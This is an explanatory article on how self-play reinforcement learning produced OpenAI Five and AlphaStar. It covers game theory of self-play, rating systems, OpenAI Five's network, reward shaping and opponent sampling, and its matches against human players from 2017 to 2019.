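# Competitive self-play in Dota 2 and StarCraft II: how the agents were trained and how far the method generalises

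## The two games, reinforcement learning and self-play

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against current or past versions of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In 2019, two systems that relied heavily on self-play reached the top level of professional video games. OpenAI Five, from the American company OpenAI, beat the world champions at Dota 2. AlphaStar, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, reached Grandmaster, the highest league of StarCraft II. It remains unclear how much of such skill carries over to a new opponent, a new rule, a new team-mate or an entirely different task.

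### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Streams of small computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march from each base towards the other. Heroes collect gold from creeps, spend it on items and grow stronger. The match ends when one team destroys the other's ancient, a structure inside the base.

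A Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's paper on its system, reports that the game runs at 30 frames a second and that OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 times a match. It also reports that for each decision the system received about 16,000 values describing what its team could see, and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. By comparison, a game of chess lasts about 80 moves with some 35 legal options at each, and a game of Go lasts about 150 moves with some 250 options at each.

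StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is normally played by two opponents. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which differ in their units, buildings and strategies. Both players begin with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player divides between expanding the economy, research and an army, while sending out scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. A player who loses every building loses the game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in the AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, that a match takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. Together, these options give about 10^26 possible choices at each step.

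The figure of 10^26 overstates how many different choices the agent has, since Vinyals and colleagues note that distinct actions often lead to similar or identical behaviour. Still, the action space is so large that random exploration almost never finds a good plan. Their example is an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft and handles them clumsily, it does worse than before, and it would need thousands of well-chosen steps in a row to discover that aircraft can win.

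Hidden information adds to the difficulty. Chess and Go players see the whole board, but players of Dota 2 and StarCraft II see only the surroundings of friendly units and buildings and have to infer the rest. A program that only partly knows the current position cannot easily use the classic chess technique of searching through possible moves and replies, especially in real time and across thousands of steps. During play, the OpenAI Five and AlphaStar networks chose actions directly from what they had observed, without searching ahead.

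### Learning from reward

An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a function that turns the history of its observations into probabilities over its next action. In both systems the policy is a neural network with well over a hundred million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The agent trains by playing games, and its parameters are changed so that it collects more reward. The simplest reward comes once, at the end of the game. AlphaStar's match result counted as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. OpenAI added shaped reward, which the agent receives for intermediate events such as gaining gold.

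An agent that receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … at successive steps is usually trained to maximise the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Berner and colleagues express γ as a horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the game time per step. With T at 0.133 seconds and γ at 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes, and a reward that far ahead counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. AlphaStar did not discount the match result, so a win counted the same at minute twenty as at minute five.

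A match result gives very little information about any one of the several thousand decisions in the match. The usual remedy is to also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation. If it predicts an even game and the agent does better than that after some action, the action gets credit. The difference between the outcome and the prediction is called the advantage. A policy gradient method then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both used actor-critic methods, which combine a policy (the actor) with a value function (the critic).

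OpenAI's variant was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent destructively large updates. PPO divides an action's new probability by the probability it had when the agent played the game. Through a rule called clipping, it stops rewarding further change once this ratio has moved a set distance from 1, typically 0.2. For an action that had a probability of 10%, the objective improves until the probability reaches 12% if the action turned out well, or 8% if it turned out badly. Changes in the wrong direction still incur their full penalty. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

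### Where the opponents come from

This training requires an opponent. A fixed opponent quickly stops being useful, because an agent that wins or loses every game gets no signal about which of its habits to change. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues explain this in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) using the standard model of win probability, an S-shaped curve plotted against the difference in skill. The curve is flat far from the middle, so a small improvement there does not measurably change the chance of winning. Self-play keeps the agent near the middle because the opponent improves exactly as fast as the agent. It also needs no human experts and can run on as many computers as the budget allows.

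Self-play had a good record before 2019. In the early 1990s, Tesauro's *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* described a neural network that learned backgammon only by playing against itself. Starting from random play and a raw description of the board, it reached a strong intermediate level. With some hand-designed features, it came close to the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human games, improved through self-play, and beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). Its successor AlphaZero used no human games and learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from self-play combined with search.

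In backgammon, chess and Go, an agent that beats an earlier version of itself is usually stronger in general. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that plain self-play depends on this assumption, called transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Where it fails, there are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. StarCraft players know a rough version of this: an early attacker beats a player who has spent everything on the economy, that player outgrows a cautious defender, and the cautious defender holds off the early attacker.

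Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of how self-play can go in circles. Suppose an agent starts with rock and always learns the best response to its latest version, meaning the policy that does best against that opponent. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so a record of those wins would look like perfect progress, even though the agent cycles through the same three strategies forever. Each new version also loses the ability to beat an opponent that the previous one could beat, which researchers call forgetting.

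Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown introduced in 1951, changes one thing. The agent answers the average of all its past selves instead of the latest one. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, start again with rock, and let the agent keep its current move until another does strictly better against the whole record. It plays rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, paper twelve times, and so on. The runs get longer and longer, but each new run matters less to the overall average:

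| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opponent's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 0.30 |
| 46 | 21.7% | 32.6% | 45.7% | 0.13 |
| 109 | 25.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 0.08 |
| 14,554 | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.0% | 0.007 |

The average approaches playing each move one third of the time, and no opponent can gain anything against that mix. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in this game and a family of larger games like it, the amount an opponent could still gain against the average shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

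Only the average strategy becomes safe here. In round 14,554 the agent is still playing scissors, as it has for nearly 300 rounds, and anyone who noticed would beat it every time. A neural network can mix its moves because it outputs probabilities, but nothing forces the latest network to match the average of its predecessors. OpenAI Five played past versions of itself in some of its training games, but Berner and colleagues say they used the latest policy, not an average one. So the theorem is at best an analogy for what OpenAI did.

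Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors are rare among the very worst strategies, extremely common at middling skill, and rare again near the top, which gives the game the outline of a spinning top. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, and their argument yields even longer cycles for StarCraft and Dota. Most of those strategies are too weak for a person to bother playing. The narrowing towards the top is a plausible hypothesis based on experiments with nine games, and it would explain why simple self-play often works better than rock-paper-scissors suggests. They argue that an agent needs a large enough set of different opponents to train against if it is to get past the wide middle. DeepMind supplied these opponents through AlphaStar's league, a population of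 agents with different roles.

### What theory guarantees

The one-third mixture is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that when every player uses it, no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. The last column of the table shows exploitability, which is how much an opponent trained or chosen to beat a policy can gain against it. Exploitability is zero at equilibrium in a fair two-player game.

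These ideas have the strongest guarantees in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that players' average strategies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium. Neither result guarantees a large win, even against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses the three moves with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

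Convergence can also be very slow. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, construct games in which the gap to equilibrium shrinks arbitrarily slowly. In one game with 76 actions per player, the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. They designed these games to converge slowly, and nobody has shown that Dota 2 or StarCraft II behaves like them. But the proof of convergence also assumes an exact best response at every step, and reinforcement learning in a large game finds only an approximate one. The guarantee is a reason to try the method in both games, but it is little help in predicting how good a particular agent will be.

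Even this limited guarantee is lost when there are more players or mixed interests. In *Battle of the Sexes*, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Both going to her event is an equilibrium, and so is both going to his. If they have learned strategies from different equilibria, they spend the evening apart. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) treats this as the central weakness of self-play outside two-player constant-sum games: a strategy that works well with copies of itself can fail with players who learned separately. Making the game zero-sum does not help once there are three players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) argues this by adding a third player to any two-player game with mixed interests. The third player does nothing and receives minus the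 sum of the others' payoffs, so the total is always zero, but the original two players still face the same difficulty.

A Dota 2 match has ten players, but *Securing Equal Share* (2024) counts it as mostly similar to a two-player zero-sum game because the two teams have opposite interests. That is fair when one policy controls all five heroes on a team, as in OpenAI Five. If an unfamiliar player controls one of those heroes, the problem of coordinating with teammates returns.

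### Ratings

Researchers track an agent's progress with a rating, a number estimated from game results and used to predict who will win. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. TrueSkill, which OpenAI used, and MMR, which Blizzard uses to match StarCraft II players, work on the same principle but in different units, and ratings can't be meaningfully compared across the three scales. An 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 8.3 points on OpenAI's TrueSkill scale, about 240 points of chess Elo and, by the formula that Vinyals and colleagues give, about 480 points of MMR.

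A single number also cannot represent a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even game between any two of them. Ratings can mislead in less extreme cases too. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. Elo ratings that fit the first two figures put A's chance against C at about 57%. The problem seems tolerable for ordinary players. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes cyclic behaviour in both StarCraft II and Dota 2 but finds that a single order still fits many players. A rating is much less informative about an opponent trying to find one particular agent's weakness.

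### Four kinds of generalisation

People who say that a game-playing agent "generalises" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

An agent that does well against a broad sample of new opponents may not withstand one who keeps probing for a flaw. AlphaStar played people on the public ladder under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues say that this does not directly measure how it would fare under repeated play. OpenAI opened its agent to the public for four days, partly to see whether anyone could find a reliable way to beat it.

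A trained agent may cope with changed rules or maps. Publishers often change these games. A few weeks before AlphaStar's test, Blizzard replaced some of the maps, and DeepMind kept to the four that AlphaStar had trained on instead of retraining it. That was reasonable, but it leaves open how AlphaStar would have played on the new maps.

An agent trained by self-play may work with people or programs that did not train alongside it. Coordinating with such partners is the *Battle of the Sexes* problem, and a high win rate against opponents is almost no evidence that the agent can do it.

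Lastly, the trained agent, or only the method used to train it, may carry over to new tasks, such as driving a car or answering questions. Berner and colleagues conjecture that their methods can solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. This conjecture is only about the training method, so a new game would still need its own simulator, reward and long training run.

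## How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, using ordinary PPO. OpenAI (2019) had expected to need new algorithms that plan at several levels at once, but found that it mostly needed more training. Most of the engineering therefore went into producing enough games and deciding what they should contain.

### The network

A program reads the state of the game and gives OpenAI Five a list of what its team can see, including the position, health and attack strength of up to 189 units. When an enemy hero walks out of sight, the network keeps receiving the hero's last visible values. Berner and colleagues used lists instead of screen pixels partly to study strategy and partly because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing bill.

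The network condenses these numbers into one vector and passes it to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that carries an internal state from each step to the next. This state lets it retain information about things that are no longer visible. The LSTM has 4,096 units and contains 84% of the network's roughly 159 million parameters. The network computes the outputs of both the policy and the value function from the LSTM's state.

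Each of the five heroes has its own copy of the network. The copies have identical parameters and nearly identical observations but separate memories, and an extra input identifies the hero each one controls. In June, OpenAI (2018) said that the copies in an early version had no explicit communication channel. In the final design, the copies share a little information before the LSTM. For a quarter of the entries in the vector, every copy receives the highest value of that entry across all five copies. Otherwise, the heroes have to coordinate by running the same policy on almost the same view of the game.

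An action has several parts. The network first picks a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell. Simple hand-written filters removed the impossible ones, which left an average of 8.1 to choose from in the two games against OG, the reigning world champions. The network also picks a target unit, a point on a nine-by-nine grid and a delay of up to three frames, and the game ignores any of these that the primary action does not need. Teleporting has its own output for choosing a target because it is so rare that, with a shared output, the far more common attacks would have drowned out what the network could learn about it. The delay was meant to allow precise timing, but the agent never learned to use it, and acting immediately worked better.

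### From game server to parameter update

A rollout worker is a machine that runs the Dota 2 engine on CPUs. It sends the heroes' observations to a separate forward-pass GPU, which collects about 60 requests, runs the network on all of them and returns the actions. The engine keeps running in the meantime, so an action chosen from one observation takes effect at the next one. This overlap saves computing time but slows the agent's reactions, which take between 167 and 267 milliseconds.

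The games run at about half normal speed because this let OpenAI fit slightly more than twice as many onto the same machines. After 256 steps, or 34 seconds of game time, the worker sends the data to an optimiser GPU and continues the match. The result is still unknown, so the value function's prediction at the end of the segment stands in for all later reward.

The optimiser cuts the segment into samples of 16 steps, about two seconds each, and stores them in a buffer that holds 4,096. For each update, every optimiser GPU draws 120 samples at random and calculates how the parameters should change. The GPUs average their results and all apply the same update. At the peak there were 1,536 optimiser GPUs, so one update used 1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120 time steps, each with five heroes. Over the whole run, batches ranged from about one million to three million steps.

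After every 32 updates, which make up one iteration, the optimisers publish a new version of the parameters to a central store called the controller. The forward-pass GPUs fetch the newest version about once a minute, and the policy they now run has been updated using the half-minute of play. A 45-minute match takes about 90 minutes at half speed, so many successive versions play each match. In an early design, workers sent data only after a match had ended, and it was hours old by the time the optimisers used it.

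| Part of the system | Job | Size during the run | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout workers | Run the game | 80,000–172,800 CPUs | about 30% |
| Forward-pass machines | Choose actions | 500–1,440 GPUs | about 30% |
| Optimisers | Update the parameters | 480–1,536 GPUs | about 30% |
| Controller and other machines | Store parameters, rate agents, other overheads | not stated | about 10% |

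The usual figure for the compute used to train OpenAI Five up to its match against OG is 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. The figure counts only the optimisers, and the run's total compute was roughly three times as large. It also omits preliminary experiments and any training before the last restart, and Berner and colleagues advise treating it with great caution. OpenAI also reports that the system played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. Training was active for about 180 days of that period, which works out at 250 years of play a day.

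### Choosing the opponents

In 80% of training games, both teams used the latest parameters. In the other 20%, the latest version played a past one. OpenAI included the games against past versions to prevent forgetting, which it called strategy collapse.

Every ten iterations, the system adds the current version to the opponent pool. The run had passed iteration 220,000 by April 2019, so the pool would have held about 22,000 versions if OpenAI kept them all. Each past version i has a score q_i, and the system draws it with probability

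p_i = e^(q_i) / (e^(q_1) + e^(q_2) + … + e^(q_N)),

where N is the number of versions in the pool. A version whose score is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to play. When the current agent beats version i, the rule lowers that version's score:

q_i ← q_i − 0.01 / (N p_i).

When the current agent loses, the scores stay the same. A new version starts with a score equal to the highest in the pool, so it is at least as likely to play as any other version.

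Suppose that the pool contains only three versions, with scores of 0, −1 and −2:

| Past version | Score | Chance of playing | Fall in score if the current agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 | 66.5% | 0.005 |
| Middle | −1 | 24.5% | 0.014 |
| Oldest | −2 | 9.0% | 0.037 |

One defeat lowers the oldest version's score seven times as much as it lowers the newest's, because the update divides by p_i and the newest version plays seven times as often. The two differences cancel exactly. On average, each game against the pool lowers a version's score by 0.01/N times the agent's win rate against it, however rarely that version plays.

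With three versions, 300 games therefore lower each score, on average, by the agent's win rate against that version. If the agent beats the newest version 50% of the time, the middle one 70% and the oldest 90%, the scores end up at about −0.5, −1.7 and −2.9, and the oldest version's chance of playing drops from 9% to about 6.5%. If the agent has instead forgotten how to beat the oldest version and wins only 10% of those games, that version's score falls only to −2.1. The other scores fall by more, so the oldest version's chance of playing rises to about 13%. The agent therefore plays more often against versions it struggles to beat, even though scores never go up.

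The shape of the distribution shows roughly how fast the agent is improving. When an agent is improving fast, it beats older versions almost every time, so their scores sink and nearly all the probability sits on recent versions. If it stopped improving, it would win about half its games against every recent version, their scores would fall together, and the distribution would flatten. Berner and colleagues plotted the distribution at several points in early training and found that the later ones included many more past versions. They took this as a sign that progress slows after a warm-up period. That is probably right, but an agent that had started losing to versions it once beat would also produce a flat distribution.

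The paper has no comparison run without past opponents, so how much they contributed is unknown. It also does not test splits other than 80/20.

### The shaped reward

OpenAI wrote the reward once, at the start of the project, based on what team members knew about the game, and made only minor changes later. These are some of the main entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
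| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | The hero who gains them |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |

The agent receives a penalty of −0.6 for killing an enemy because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are rewarded separately. The penalty brings the total reward down to a sensible level.

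The reward for health uses its own formula, which OpenAI never tuned. A hero with a fraction x of full health has a health value of (x + 1 − (1 − x)^4)/2, and the agent receives a reward of twice any change in that value. Losing the last quarter of a hero's health reduces the reward by about 0.93, compared with about 0.25 for the first quarter. This matches the way people play, since a hero close to death is in much more danger than one with a minor injury.

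OpenAI adjusted the rewards in three ways, first to correct for time. Heroes become so strong late in a match that they collect far more gold and experience than at the start, so an agent trained on the raw totals would concentrate on the endgame. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for the match result by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the time in minutes. At the start, a hero earns the same reward for collecting 833 gold as for winning. After half an hour, it has to collect almost 3,900 gold to earn that much.

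The second adjustment subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. OpenAI said it did this to keep the agents from finding situations that rewarded both teams. Otherwise, two copies of the same policy could both score well by collecting gold without fighting each other. After the subtraction, if every hero on both sides gains 100 gold, the net reward for each is zero.

The last adjustment, team spirit, settles how far teammates share rewards. If a hero earns ρ, the team's average is ρ̄ and team spirit is τ, the hero receives

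r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

If one hero earns a reward of 1, nobody else earns anything, and team spirit is 0.3, the team's average reward is 0.2. The hero who earned the reward receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each of the four teammates receives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the team's total is still 1. Each of the five enemies loses 0.2, which brings the sum over all ten heroes to zero. The hero would have kept the whole reward if team spirit were 0, while all five teammates would have received 0.2 each if it were 1.

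OpenAI Five was trained with a setting called team spirit, which controlled how much the heroes on a team shared their rewards, from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (full sharing). Full sharing suits Dota 2 because it is a team game, but it makes it harder for an agent early in training to learn which hero's action earned the reward. Team spirit started at 0.3 and rose to 1 during training. In small experiments on early training, Berner and colleagues found that 0 worked best at the very start and 0.5 gave the fastest learning once agents were somewhat stronger. They expected 1 to be best later but did not test it.

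Berner and colleagues also trained an agent in a small run that rewarded only the result of the match. To their surprise, it reached a TrueSkill of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written bot that can defeat beginners and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG. It needed far more games than an agent with the shaped reward, and it played the opening poorly but learned to coordinate fights near the end. When OpenAI trained its earlier bot for one-against-one matches from wins alone, the bot learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving at the level of semi-professionals. An agent can therefore learn a good deal of Dota 2 without the extra rewards, but nobody has shown that it could reach the top without them with a practical amount of computing.

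Some rewards turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach its one-against-one bot to creep block, which means walking in front of its own creeps to slow them down. A two-against-two agent, left training while a team member was on holiday, later learned to do this without such a reward.

The shaped reward also had a drawback, because maximising it is not quite the same as winning. While looking into a failed change to the network, a team member found that setting 128 of the learned parameters to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because it raised the win rate but left the shaped reward about the same. They could not explain why zero was a special value for those parameters.

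### Randomising the training games

In the first games, the heroes wandered around the map. According to OpenAI, an early version learned within hours to collect gold and fight over the middle of the map, and after several days it consistently used basic human strategies. But when two copies of one policy play each other, they can keep repeating the same strategies and never encounter most of what a human opponent might do.

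OpenAI added a small entropy bonus to the training objective, which rewarded the agent for spreading its probability over several actions, and reduced the bonus as training went on. In early training, the default bonus worked best. Removing it slowed learning but did not stop it, and a much larger bonus made the play too random.

The other remedy was to vary the games. OpenAI learned this from its one-against-one bot, which in March 2017 could beat other bots but struggled against people. The team randomised the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the bot began to beat people. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, the team increased the randomisation and the player started to lose. These results only suggest that randomisation helped, because the bot was also getting more training during this time.

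OpenAI Five's training games varied in these ways:

- **Heroes.** The system drew both teams at random from the available heroes, so the agent could not rely on a favourite line-up.
- **Starting state.** Heroes began with slightly different amounts of gold, experience, armour, speed and other attributes.
- **Items.** The system added, removed and swapped items in each hero's standard shopping list, which exposed the agent to opponents with unusual equipment.
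- **Roshan.** This powerful monster sits at a fixed place on the map and kills weak heroes who attack it. An agent that met it early would learn to stay away for good, so OpenAI set its health at random between zero and the full amount. Sometimes even a weak team could then kill it and discover the reward.
- **Lanes.** Three main paths, or lanes, connect the two bases, and the system assigned each hero to some of them.

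OpenAI introduced lane assignments to correct a bad habit. At one stage, the agents always walked down one lane as a group of five and fought anyone they met. This worked well in the short term but gave up the gold and experience available in the other two lanes, and any single hero who left the group would have done worse. OpenAI began to subtract 0.15 from a hero's reward for each second it spent in the wrong lane, up to a randomly chosen time in the match. Seven seconds in the wrong lane therefore reduced a hero's reward slightly more than dying did.

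Assigning heroes to lanes was a sensible idea, but Berner and colleagues later concluded that it may have been unnecessary, because agents trained with lane assignments did little better than agents trained without them. They did not report similar tests for Roshan or the starting state, so those choices rest on the team's judgement, which was evidently good enough to produce a champion.

### What people wrote by hand

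OpenAI Five did not control everything its heroes did. Hand-written rules still handled four jobs in the final version:

- **Buying items.** Each hero followed a fixed shopping list, and a simple rule restocked healing items and other supplies.
- **Improving abilities.** Heroes gain new levels of their abilities in an order that the script fixed in advance.
- **Carrying items.** A hero can use only some of the items it holds, and a rule kept roughly the most valuable ones ready.
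- **The courier.** This unit brings purchases from the shop to the heroes.

The scripts occasionally used the network's predictions. Someone on each team has to buy shared items such as wards, which reveal part of the map. In human teams, this is usually the poorest player. The network predicted how the heroes would rank in wealth at the end of the match, and the script used this ranking to decide who should buy these items.

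After OpenAI Five lost twice in August 2018, OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) listed removing the remaining scripts as a next step, but they were never removed. Berner and colleagues believe that the agent would have played better without them, but saw no reason to continue once it was beating the best human players. Giving the agent control of a scripted decision was also risky, because if it used a new action badly at first, it might quickly learn never to use it, even in the few situations where it would help.

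Small changes to the rules around the scripts could alter how the agent played. OpenAI had given every hero its own courier, which enemies could not kill, whereas a normal team at the time shared one vulnerable courier. The five couriers delivered a constant supply of healing items, so heroes never had to retreat, and OpenAI Five developed a style of relentless attack that OpenAI linked directly to the couriers. OpenAI switched to the normal rule shortly before the August losses, six days before it reported them, and did not blame the switch for them.

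OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. The final agent supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI also removed the Illusion Rune and three items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have complicated the software.

OpenAI Five learned almost entirely without human data, though OpenAI often described it as using none. The agent never imitated recorded matches. Berner and colleagues mention the one use of human data in a footnote. When the system randomly added items to a hero's shopping list, it chose them according to how often people buy them for that hero.

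Much human knowledge came in by other routes. People chose to reward gold, towers and staying alive, and set the size of each reward. They also noticed the single-lane habit and tried to correct it. The paper's acknowledgements include thanks to Michael Cohen, who writes as Tortedelini, for guides and item builds. OpenAI Five learned on its own to move, fight and coordinate, but experienced players had already made many of the slower decisions for it.

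### Drafting

Before a normal match, the two teams take turns choosing heroes. This draft matters a lot because some heroes work well together and others counter them. OpenAI Five trained only on random line-ups, so it never learned to draft. OpenAI later used a by-product of training to add this ability.

In late June 2018, the team added an output to the network that predicted the probability of winning, so that people could see how the agent rated its position. Most 34-second segments ended before the match did, so the training target for this output was usually the network's own prediction at the end of the segment. Only the last segment used the real result, and over many updates its influence spread back to predictions for earlier parts of the match.

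At the first frame of a match, almost nothing varies except the heroes, so the predicted chance of winning serves as a rating of the line-ups. Seventeen heroes can form two teams of five in 4,900,896 ways, few enough to calculate the prediction for each in advance. The drafting program then chose the hero that gave OpenAI Five the highest predicted chance of winning if the opponents made the best possible replies, the same principle that classic chess programs use. In the first game against the human team OG, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick, which was a poor choice by the program's estimate.

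The first public trial was an exhibition match in August 2018 against five strong players, four of them with professional experience. OpenAI (2018) reported that the drafting system, which then covered 18 heroes and 11 million match-ups, took one week of work to build. After the first draft, the network predicted a 95% chance of winning, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even, and OpenAI Five won in under 22 minutes. It also won the second game, with a predicted chance of 76.2%. For the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad line-up for OpenAI Five, which lost with a predicted chance of 2.9%. Three games are too few to check whether the probabilities were accurate, but the network could clearly distinguish a good draft from a terrible one.

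The predictions are biased because they come from games in which the same policy, or a past version of it, plays both sides. They measure how well OpenAI Five uses a hero, which may differ from how well a person would. The network gave a low value to Earthshaker, whose Fissure ability depends on judging angles and distances, and Berner and colleagues explain that the agent was bad at using it. The predictions are therefore well suited to choosing OpenAI Five's own heroes but less reliable for judging an opponent's choices, because a human team with a skilled Earthshaker player would be stronger than the network predicted.

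## OpenAI Five against human players

### The one-against-one bot

OpenAI first took on professionals in August 2017 with a bot that played one-against-one matches, a much smaller problem than the full game. *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (Alex Irpan, 2017) pointed out that both sides used the same hero, Shadow Fiend, so the bot had only one character to learn and a single policy could play both sides.

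OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives the results day by day. On 7 August the bot won eight of nine games against three strong players. It then beat Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0 and SumaiL, the best one-against-one player, 6–0. SumaiL called the bot unbeatable, although he won two of three games against the previous day's version. On 11 August the bot beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0 at The International, Dota 2's annual world championship.

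The bot's one loss on 7 August was to the professional Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight that it would normally have won, then healed himself and killed it. OpenAI explained that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never met an opponent with an early wand. The team added the item to the training games.

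OpenAI then let visitors at The International try to beat the bot by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

- **Leading creeps away.** A player could repeatedly attract the bot's creeps as they appeared, until dozens of them were chasing the player around the map. Without them, the bot's tower eventually fell.
- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items made the player much faster than the bot at the start, which allowed a quick first kill. The player then had to turn that lead into a second one.
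- **Landing early spells.** Several very good players killed the bot at the lowest level by hitting it with three to five spells in quick succession.

The first method needs little skill, and a human beginner would soon notice that something was wrong. The bot had played an enormous number of games, but only against opponents that played to win in roughly the same way. OpenAI thought it could fix each weakness by adding the tactic to training, but expected the five-against-five game to need a system that could handle unfamiliar situations. The bot also lost to ordinary play. Kollortz (2019), in *Open AI Five*, dates the first such win by a professional to 7 September, less than a month after the Dendi match.

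### From amateurs to the world champions

OpenAI Five's record starts in 2018. Berner and colleagues list its major matches, and the conditions changed between almost all of them. In a mirror match, both teams use the same heroes.

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and an audience team | 4–0 | Mirror matches, several couriers, no invisibility |
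| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Drafted, several couriers; the audience chose the agent's heroes in the third game |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 | Drafted, several couriers |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | Line-ups set in advance, one courier |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 | Two set line-ups, one draft |
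| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 | One set line-up, one draft, two mirror matches |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 | Drafted |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Drafted |

OpenAI Five won one game and lost four against professional teams up to The International, then won all twelve it played against them afterwards. The restrictions cannot explain the improvement, because most of the early games were played under easier rules than the later ones.

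The two losses at The International were single games played on consecutive days. paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, won in 52 minutes, and the Chinese team won in 46. A third party had chosen the heroes, so OpenAI Five could not use its drafting program. OpenAI reported that the agent kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. It said paiN then won with what it called high-level strategic pushes. The esports site WIN.gg noticed that the heroes spent too long around the monster Roshan and sometimes placed piles of wards in questionable spots.

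Up to that point, every game OpenAI Five lost had lasted longer than any it won, with its longest win taking under 32 minutes and its shortest loss almost 36. This fits Berner and colleagues' description of early versions, which looked for big group fights instead of saving up resources and could not recover if the opponents avoided those fights and pulled ahead. By October the agent could also win long games. Two of its three games against Team Lithium lasted more than 48 minutes.

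OpenAI attributed the turnaround to eight times as much training compute. The extra compute probably explains most of the improvement, although the team also doubled the size of the network's LSTM three days after the second loss.

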